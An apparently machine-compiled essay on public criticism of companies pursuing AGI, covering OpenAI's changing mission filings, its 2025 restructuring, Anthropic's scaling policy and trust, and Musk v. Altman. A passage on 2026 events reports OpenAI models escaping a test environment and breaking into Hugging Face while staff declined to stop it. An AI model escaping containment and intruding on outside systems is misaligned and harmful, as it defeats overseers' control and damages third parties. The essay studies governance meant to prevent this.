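# Public criticism of companies that set out to build artificial general intelligence

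## The companies' stated missions and the main objections to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models say openly that they aim to build it, and some also say it could kill everyone. Critics have asked for years why a private company should attempt this. Some believe the companies and want them to stop, while others suspect that talk of AGI is mostly a way to raise money.

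Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Containment means keeping a system secure and under control. Suleyman (2025) distinguishes the two in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a statement of aims for Microsoft's AI group. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, is a public benefit corporation.

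### What the developers say they are for

DeepMind was the first of these companies. Google DeepMind, which combines it with Google's Brain team, says DeepMind started in 2010 with an approach for "building general AI systems". Google DeepMind still expects AI to lead eventually to AGI, but its mission statement in *Finding humour in AI*, a page about creative uses of the technology, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and doesn't mention AGI.

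OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that would advance "digital intelligence" for the good of humanity as a whole, with no need to make money (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers, among them Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel, had committed $1 billion. The announcement referred to "human-level AI". By the time it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI said its mission was to "build safe AGI" and spread the benefits widely. Its 2018 Charter stated the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the wording has changed several times in the company's filings.

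Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, describes its mission in different terms. It calls itself "an AI safety and research company" in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its certificate of incorporation states its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company writes that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but must prepare for the one it expects.

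Among the later entrants is xAI, which Musk founded in 2023. DW's *AI Lexicon — X* (2024) quotes its mission as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe". When Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, the announcement described their joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe", according to Fortune (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, calls itself "dedicated to making AGI a reality" in a short self-description that mentions neither safety nor public benefit. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg promised to bring superintelligence to everyone. In November 2025, Microsoft adopted the goal of what Suleyman calls humanist superintelligence,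 meaning very capable systems, often specialised by field, that stay under human control. Until then, Fortune (2025) reported, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had kept it from pursuing its own AGI research and from training models above a set amount of computing power.

New companies have tended to present themselves as correcting a fault in earlier developers. OpenAI's founders contrasted their non-profit with Google. According to Wikipedia's *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, Sutskever left OpenAI believing that it was neglecting safety for commercial opportunities, and his new company advertises a business model insulated from short-term commercial pressure. In his letter, Zuckerberg set Meta apart from unnamed rivals who he said would automate all valuable work and leave humanity on a dole. Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI. Some of the objections that outsiders now raise were first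 raised by founders as reasons for starting another company.

### Five objections

Some critics hold that the goal is too dangerous for anyone to pursue. The AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in a 2025 book whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, pretty much sums up the argument (*Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work*, The Irish Times, October 2025). The usual reasoning is that people can correct a faulty program only while it can't stop them, and a superintelligence with faulty goals could. Developers concede much of this. Suleyman wrote that he had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with "a reassuring answer" to how to guarantee safety. In reply, Safe Superintelligence proposes to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. OpenAI relies partly on what it calls iterative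 deployment, releasing successive systems so that society can adjust to each. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) defends this approach but adds that technical work on alignment must go on too. Both plans assume that what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for much stronger ones, and critics and developers mostly disagree about that assumption.

Another objection is that profit and competition will defeat the companies' good intentions. Critics call the mechanism "race dynamics", meaning that each developer becomes less cautious because it fears that a rival will finish first. Researchers interviewed for the NPR report *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) said that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. Suleyman, who works in the industry, describes the same situation as a collective action problem in which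 less safe models may develop faster. Anthropic's founders drew the opposite lesson. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A critic could respond that every competitor can use the same reasoning.

Another objection is that the public never consented to the project and has little power to enforce the companies' promises. Within days of OpenAI's launch, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked who gets to define the "good outcome" it had promised to all (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). He added that some of its backers held libertarian views that the wider public might not share. Ten years later, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), an advisory group convened by OpenAI, found enthusiasm for the mission among the community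 organisations it consulted, but also questions about a world in which "all" too often ends up meaning "some". The commission trusted the commitment of the people it met at OpenAI, but that trust does not address the objection that the public has little power over the company.

Anthropic acknowledges that incorporating as a public benefit corporation gives its directors legal room to consider people other than stockholders but does not make them directly accountable to those people, since only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. It therefore created a trust of financially disinterested members to choose part of its board, and eventually a majority. Altman, writing for OpenAI, has said that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and "not just" from AI labs, but neither his statement nor Anthropic's trust gives ordinary citizens a vote.

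Other critics are more concerned with the harm AI does now than with what AGI might do one day. They argue that the pursuit of AGI draws attention and money away from present harms and lets companies excuse them. The Irish Times reported that many attendees at an October 2025 conference of the University of Southampton and the Royal Society said that a promised better future did not excuse AI companies from dealing with the problems they cause now. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, proposed asking "what exactly does the machine do?" instead of whether it is intelligent. The announcement of the SpaceX merger fits this criticism. Some countries had recently blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for producing sexualised deepfake images of women, but Fortune noted that Musk's post about the merger did not mention Grok. One reply to these critics is that a company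 can pursue AGI and address present harms at the same time, and that medical or scientific benefits from more general systems would also help people alive now. Judging whether companies do both requires looking at their budgets and conduct rather than their mission statements.

Finally, some critics think that the goal is ill-defined, a sales pitch, or both. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, while its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system might meet the first definition but not the second if it could do most paid office work but lacked the judgement that people associate with being smart. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) called AGI an "often ambiguous term", and The Irish Times reports that Altman has conceded it is not a "super-useful" one. The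 same column says that the industry has used the idea to justify a colossal spending spree. It also cites a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76 per cent of 475 mostly academic respondents thought current approaches unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. That figure is dated, because systems are far more capable at the end of 2026 than they were when the respondents answered, but these improvements make it more pressing to know what would count as AGI.

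These objections rest on different assumptions, so treating them as a single case would be a mistake. Critics who call AGI too dangerous to build assume that the companies may well succeed, while those who call it a sales pitch often doubt that they will. The second group may also regard warnings of extinction as part of the pitch, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful. The first group wants developers to stop or slow down, while the second wants them to build systems for defined purposes and wants investors to examine the accounts more closely. Evidence of rapid progress strengthens the first group's case and weakens the second's, at least on feasibility.

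Some objections don't depend on whether AGI is near, so critics who disagree about that can still agree that competition corrupts good intentions or that the public deserves a say. A critic can also consistently believe that the goal is vague and that pursuing it is dangerous, because a company can build something harmful while working toward a goal it never defined.

### Criticism before 2023

People worried about corporate races before any of these developers existed. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy most feared self-replication, because an engineered organism or tiny machine that copies itself could spread from a single laboratory accident, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Government laboratories had developed most earlier weapons of mass destruction, but companies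 were developing these new technologies for commercial use, under competitive pressure and in the hope of large profits. Joy judged defensive shields and escape into space to be hopeless or dangerous in themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy drew heavily on the history of the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos began work because they feared Hitler would get the weapon first, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this to momentum and thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk because such races are so hard to end. Markoff (2000) described the essay as a break from the industry's usual optimism. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply of May 2000, technological optimists accused Joy of ignoring earlier thinking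 about future technologies and called the talk of relinquishment unrealistic. Joy had partly acknowledged the difficulty, writing that humanity could see what to relinquish if it could first agree on what it wanted.

By the early 2010s, a smaller group of people worried about AI in particular, and about a race to build it that careful developers would lose. They hoped the best researchers would understand the stakes and cooperate. The blogger Scott Alexander recalled that hope, and the "lurking fear" beneath it, in *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch.

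OpenAI's founders told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted there to be many AIs, controlled by many people. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said that it would be open source and usable by everyone, so that many AIs could restrain the occasional bad actor. Alexander answered with a parable set in the 1920s. A group of elites, afraid that one nation would monopolise the atomic bomb, invents a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and posts the instructions to every household, even though a small mistake in assembly would destroy a hemisphere.

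Alexander makes the argument behind the parable with two imaginary AI builders. Dr. Good will test an AI until confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral will not bother, and so works faster and wins any fair race. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral need not even do the research. Alexander recognized that how much this matters depends on how fast AI improves and how easily people can control it. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, wide distribution makes sense as a guard against monopoly. But if AI goes from well below human ability to well above it in a very short time (a "hard takeoff"), or if its makers cannot reliably give it the goals they intend, giving everyone a copy would not protect anyone.

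Alexander then argued that the dangers openness was meant to prevent were less serious than they seemed. Governments can break up a monopoly, and software is an unlikely source of inequality because it can be copied cheaply. In his view, a company could overpower a government only if its AI advanced too fast for officials to respond, which is also when publishing the designs would be most reckless. This argument depends on treating rule by one company as a minor evil compared with extinction. Not everyone who feared AGI would accept that ranking. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement about openness both within and outside the AI safety community, and thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

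Alexander's post criticized openness more than the aim of building AGI, and OpenAI later moved some way towards its critics. In its Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The objection about racing was harder to address. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another early critique, argued that a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone, even though both companies spent money on safety research. Alexander had guessed that OpenAI's founders knew this and were acting in desperation, hoping to push a careful team to the front of a race already under way.

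The same charge later extended to the critics' own circle. In 2023 a commenter on a forum thread by Akash, *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, wrote that, "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", the AI safety community had created the AGI race. But the charge is hard to judge without considering the counterfactuals. Google's Brain team had been at work since 2011, and nobody can know how much slower AI progress would have been that decade without OpenAI.

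### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- February 2023: OpenAI sets out its approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In March Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compares it to a fine statement on climate change from ExxonMobil.
- March 2023: An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asks developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months.
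- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement that treats extinction from AI as a global priority.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo resigns from OpenAI and refuses a non-disparagement clause, risking millions in equity, according to the notes to the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*.
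- June 2024: Sutskever founds Safe Superintelligence, a month after leaving OpenAI.
- July 2025: Zuckerberg declares superintelligence "in sight" and commits Meta to it.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- October 2025: OpenAI adopts a new corporate structure.
- November 2025: Microsoft, free of its earlier restriction, forms a superintelligence team.
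- February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- April 2026: Altman publishes new principles for OpenAI, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) finds more conciliatory and more political than the 2018 Charter.
- July 2026: Demonstrators march through San Francisco under the name "Stop the AI Race".
- September 2026: A resignation at Anthropic and a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents draw wide public attention.
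- During 2026: Some developers themselves call for slower growth in AI capabilities.

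## What the missions promise in writing, and who can enforce them

American charities must file a public tax return each year that includes a brief description of their mission. OpenAI began as a charity and has filed one for every year since 2016. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* is a good dated record of the company's stated purpose, and an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. Willison notes that the mission description has some legal weight, since the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and still deserves its exemption.

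### OpenAI's mission, year by year

OpenAI has used six versions of the text so far.

| Tax year | Aim | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole", and share plans openly | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the sentence on openness | The same | Yes |
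| 2020 | The same, but "humanity" without "as a whole" | The same | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | As in 2021, plus the word "safely" | Yes |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | No |

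The last change drew the most criticism. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, pointed out in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* that OpenAI had dropped "safely" just as it was becoming more focused on profit. Gioino (2026) then overstated the loss in a press article, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writing that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. OpenAI used the word in two of the eight. The 2021 entry, reproduced in Intellispect's *Openai Inc*, has "benefits humanity" with no adverb. The count in Gioino's title is also wrong, because six versions make five changes. But Gioino was right that OpenAI removed all language about safety from its mission statement, since the mission field had mentioned safe AI technology every year until the latest return.

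In eight consecutive tax returns, OpenAI said it was unconstrained by a need to generate financial return, and it has now dropped that phrase too. Altman signed the return for 2023, which still contained the phrase, on 13 November 2024, about five weeks after Delaware's attorney general opened a review of OpenAI's plan to convert to a for-profit company. He signed the return for 2024, which omitted it, on 17 November 2025, three weeks after a new corporate structure took effect. OpenAI had made a smaller cut earlier. In its return for 2022, it described its affiliates as legally bound to follow "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", "unencumbered by profit incentives". A year later it wrote only that they were legally bound to pursue the mission.

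For critics of the goal itself, 2021 may be the more interesting year. In the mission field of its return, OpenAI went from saying it wanted to help the world build safe AI to saying it would itself build general-purpose AI. But OpenAI had already written in its 2018 Charter that it would try to build AGI directly, and elsewhere in its 2020 return it called its mission "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". The mission field trailed the company's plans by some years, so it is a poor guide to when anyone at OpenAI changed their mind.

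### A retreat, or a return to older wording?

The new sentence in the tax form matches the opening of the Charter almost word for word, and OpenAI also used it in March 2019 when it created its for-profit arm. OpenAI (2019) said it would pursue the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" and sharing the benefits. The company pointed to this history when it announced the restructuring. Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". By this account, the new wording brings the tax form into line with a mission that OpenAI had stated publicly for seven years.

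The defence is mostly right about safety. OpenAI added "safely" to its filings four years after it wrote the Charter, and the phrase "safely benefits humanity" still appears in the 2024 return, in a passage about the committee that oversees safety at the company. But in the Charter, the mission sentence introduces a set of commitments, including that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", while in the tax return it stands alone. The Charter also has nothing as blunt as the old phrase about financial return. So the change looks like a return to older wording on safety and a weaker commitment on money, and critics have concentrated on safety, where their complaint is weaker.

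Ebrahim argues more convincingly that if neither the nonprofit nor the company mentions safety in its mission, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. State officials had already partly addressed this problem in October 2025 by setting conditions under which directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety matters. Directors still have to work out how much caution the mission implies.

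### Promises to step aside or to stop

The Charter's most unusual commitment is to help a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, instead of competing with it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI named no outsider to judge whether a rival has the right values, takes safety seriously, and will more likely than not build AGI within two years. A company in a close race has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are too careless or too far from AGI to qualify for help. The clause also depends on the Charter's definition of AGI, and two developers could easily disagree about how close anyone is to meeting it.

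In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI nonetheless cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. It said the cap was there so that it would not try to capture unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". OpenAI has since abolished the cap, and the clause's status is unclear. After Altman published new principles in April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That month Altman also wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. This is in tension with the clause, whose purpose is to let one careful project finish without competition.

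Yet the Charter still has some official standing. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which let OpenAI restructure, requires the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, welcomed this. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", but notes that the promise to assist a rival would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. Ten months later the group was still asking OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and to describe any preparations for using it.

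Anthropic made a more general promise to stop and has since replaced it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what those models required. In February 2026 it issued a new version that dropped this promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and mentions delaying development only if the company considers itself ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic said it made the change because the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued.

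That reasoning is hard to dismiss, but Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in 2023, when it already had competitors. A promise to stop matters most when rivals have not stopped. If the promise applies only while Anthropic is in the lead, it no longer covers the case that worried people in the first place. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company under pressure would have broken the old promise anyway, and that a weaker promise it keeps is worth more. Nobody outside the company could have tested this by holding Anthropic to the original text, because Anthropic could amend the policy itself.

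### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A developer's board is the first body that could hold it to its mission, and in 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power to do so than most. Not For Private Gain explained that the commercial arm's operating agreement put the charitable mission ahead of everything else. The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which was ready to hire them, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. OpenAI listed three voting directors in its return for that year.

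According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of legal developments in the Harvard Law Review, the episode suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its initial commitments despite its unusual structure. Microsoft was both an investor and a supplier, and OpenAI could not replace its workforce. In its 2022 return, the OpenAI nonprofit also disclosed that four of the directors, officers and leading employees it listed held "profits interests", or rights to a share of future profits, in an affiliate.

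The affair may not have tested the mission at all. The directors said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but they did not publicly accuse him of abandoning the mission or creating a particular danger. A board with a clearer complaint might have kept more of the staff on its side. Still, the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the employees and the main supplier of computing power are willing to follow him.

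### The attorneys general and the October 2025 restructuring

Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose, but a state official can sue on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the legal representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority over OpenAI because it operates and holds charitable assets there.

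Both offices used this power when OpenAI tried to change its structure. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business and the nonprofit support charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept shares but no control. After the attorneys general intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In a letter to the California office that month, OpenAI (2025) stressed that the new company would have the same mission and that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit more resources. The attorneys general agreed in late October not to object.

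At closing, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47. The foundation will also receive additional shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Gioino wrote that the foundation had ceded almost three-quarters of its control, but that figure describes ownership. Control depends on a special class of stock, called Class N, and on conditions that the two states negotiated:

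- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs its written consent to change the mission or sell itself.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
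- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one other foundation director must also serve on the foundation's board alone.
- The company must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.

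The California memorandum cannot end unless both parties agree in writing, and disputes under it go to the San Francisco Superior Court. It makes enforcement easier for the attorney general than it was under the general law of charities, because an official can now point to a missed report or a missing director instead of having to prove a breach of duty. The 21 days' notice gives the attorney general a chance to go to court but no veto. The foundation's most important powers last only as long as it holds its Class N stock, and the memorandum leaves the decision to give up that stock "if ever" to the foundation's own board.

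Not For Private Gain found the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal, but critics judge it a loss compared with the structure OpenAI had from 2019. The nonprofit used to control the management of the commercial arm, and now its guaranteed authority covers safety and security decisions and the choice of directors. Profit and mission might conflict over lobbying, for example, where the rule about considering only the mission does not clearly apply. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, but both arrangements have ended. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the founders had chosen a nonprofit because they thought a profit-driven developer would harm the public.

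The financial exchange is harder to judge. Under the old structure, the nonprofit held about 2 per cent of the equity but was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. It now owns far more of the company but has lost its claim to profits above the caps. That is a good trade if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large success, but a bad one if AGI earns the enormous profits the caps were designed for, which is the outcome the company was founded to prepare for. OpenAI has not published enough about the old caps or the new share rights for outsiders to calculate the difference. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the tenfold target gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public might need caution.

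Shareholders can still remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, a removal that the foundation opposes would need the support of about nine-tenths of the other shares, so Microsoft could block it by siding with the foundation. The foundation's ability to resist a removal will weaken if OpenAI issues new shares that reduce the foundation's percentage.

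A more immediate problem is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. *Our structure* lists eleven foundation directors, including Altman, and names only Kolter as sitting outside the company's board. It still says a second such director will be appointed within a year of the restructuring, a deadline that fell in late October 2026. OpenAI argues that shared membership avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission and the business moving together. The California memorandum tries to limit the conflict of interest with annual training on directors' duties, a modest remedy for people who must represent humanity on one board and balance its interests against those of investors on the other.

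### How the safeguards have worked so far

The committee has used its powers at least a little. Kolter testified in court in 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", that requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging but pointed out that the public does not know which models were delayed or why.

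The group's September 2026 review was much less positive about the events of that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 27 June, staff had connected suspicious activity with the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The states had placed decisions of this kind under the nonprofit's authority. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

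The committee may also lack the time and staff to find out for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them supervise the company. OpenAI's nonprofit reported 11 employees on its tax return for 2020, two for 2023 and one for 2024. It has since hired people, mainly for grant-making, and the company must lend it staff if the nonprofit reasonably asks.

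OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out when a model is safe to develop or release. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California law on advanced AI and with European rules. OpenAI can face penalties in California if it breaks the commitments in the second document. According to Not For Private Gain, the second document is narrower. It omits the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and it mostly covers models released to customers, while the older framework also covers models that staff use internally.

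A charitable explanation is that lawyers write cautiously whenever a document can lead to a fine. Still, the state can enforce the weaker promises, while the stronger ones depend on the company and its committee. OpenAI had also planned to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the critical level, but it classed its model Astra as critical in cyber security before doing so. In August it announced that it would revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

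### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI and one of its donors, has also tried to enforce its mission. In 2024 he sued Sam Altman and OpenAI, arguing that they had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he gave money. The case went to trial in 2026 before an advisory jury, whose findings the judge was free to reject. The jurors found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge accepted their finding.

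Nobody therefore ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. A time limit protects a defendant whether or not the complaint is true, so the result neither vindicates OpenAI nor confirms Musk's accusation. Musk was in any case not well placed to represent the public, since he owns a competing developer and would gain if OpenAI were held back. But the trial did put people under oath, and without it Kolter's account of the two delays might never have become public.

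The result is discouraging for future critics. Few people have given OpenAI enough money to claim that it broke a promise to them personally, and anyone who has must now expect a dispute over when they should have noticed the alleged breach.

### Anthropic's trust, its founders and the law on public benefit

Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent, so no attorney general oversees it on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's account of the filing, after the sale the trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do that without losing this vote. It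 lapses only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

Public shareholders will have almost no control under this arrangement, which is an advantage for anyone who fears that investors will push a developer to cut corners. Outsiders, however, have to trust two small groups, the trustees and the founders, and neither answers to the public. The trust's power has no end date, but the terms that grant it can be amended. The trust has not yet faced anything like OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, so nobody knows whether its members could dismiss a popular chief executive without being forced to reverse the decision.

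Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which provides less public enforcement than the name suggests. Directors must take account of stockholders, the stated benefit, and people whom the company materially affects. By default, they have no duty to put the benefit first, as Not For Private Gain argued about OpenAI's plan. Under the statute, they also owe no duty to a member of the public merely because that person has an interest in the benefit.

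Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares. At the value implied by the foundation's stake in October 2025, 2 per cent of OpenAI was worth about $10 billion. Once a company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold drops to $2 million worth of shares if that is less, so a moderately rich critic or a small fund could afford to sue if OpenAI went public. But the law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. A board that released a risky model after reading a safety report and discussing competition would probably meet that test.

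OpenAI's directors work under a stricter safety rule than Anthropic's because Delaware and California insisted on it. No state has imposed such a condition on Anthropic, which relies on its trust to choose directors who care about the mission. OpenAI has more outside supervision on paper, despite its more controversial restructuring, because it began as a charity. State officials have no comparable chance to impose conditions on a developer that starts as an ordinary company.

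### What a document can settle

Documents can settle some disputes about the missions. Anyone can check that OpenAI used "safely" in two tax returns, that the phrase about financial return disappeared between November 2024 and November 2025, and that the foundation lost its claim to profits above a cap. Intent is much harder to infer from the documents, because the same sentence could come from a lawyer tidying up a form or an executive giving up a principle.

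Outsiders also cannot learn from a charter what a safety committee heard before it approved a model, or whether its members felt free to refuse. OpenAI has not published the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority or explained which decisions count as "safety and security" issues. The company could answer some of these questions in its first public report on progress toward the mission. Otherwise, critics depend on testimony from people who were present, including former employees whose departure terms discouraged them from speaking.

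## Whether it makes sense to build what one calls dangerous

A developer could keep every promise in its charter and still be building a technology that its own leaders say might kill everyone. The National Catholic Reporter quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who compared the heads of the four big American AI companies to prophets who all say the technology is so dangerous "that I have to do it and nobody else". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) is harsher about Altman and Musk and treats their warnings as a kind of politics.

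A company can consistently call AGI dangerous and build it if the alternative is worse, just as a virologist can grow a lethal virus to make a vaccine without being a hypocrite. Developers defend their work this way, using several claims that people often conflate: someone will build AGI anyway, a careful developer in the lead can raise everyone's standards, safety research needs the newest models, and gradual release gives society time to adapt. A company could accept that AGI is inevitable and still conclude that it should stay out. To justify taking part, it has to show that the world is better off with one more competitor.

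### Would someone else build it anyway?

In its February 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable, because the benefits are so great. But few criticisms of the race depend on stopping AGI forever. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that there are other paths between never building superintelligence and building it as quickly as possible. A claim about what will happen eventually doesn't settle the question for any one company, which is how much sooner AGI will arrive because of its work.

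Societies have also held back some technologies that scientists could have pursued, such as human cloning. AGI is harder to hold back because it could bring much larger profits and many companies already have the skills to work on it.

The claim that AGI research would continue without any one company has become more plausible since 2015, partly because developers acted on it. So many companies have joined the field that any of them can now make the claim truthfully. It is much less clear whether it was true when OpenAI started.

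### The race to the top

Anthropic lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its company values. The idea is that a developer with strong products and visible safety practices changes what customers, employees and regulators expect, so rivals have to copy those practices. In Time's *Inside Anthropic* (2024), Amodei argued that the way the company competes could start this process.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test so far of whether it makes sense to build what one calls dangerous. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. Blockchain News reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

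That is evidence for the premise, but rivals copied the policy before it had required much sacrifice from anyone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. GovAI saw merit in the honesty of the change but worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more hostile commentary, asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

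Rivals that follow a leader when it tightens its rules may also follow when it loosens them. So far, Anthropic has helped spread the practice of publishing safety policies, but it has not shown that a leader can make its rivals more willing to stop development.

### Do safety researchers need the newest models?

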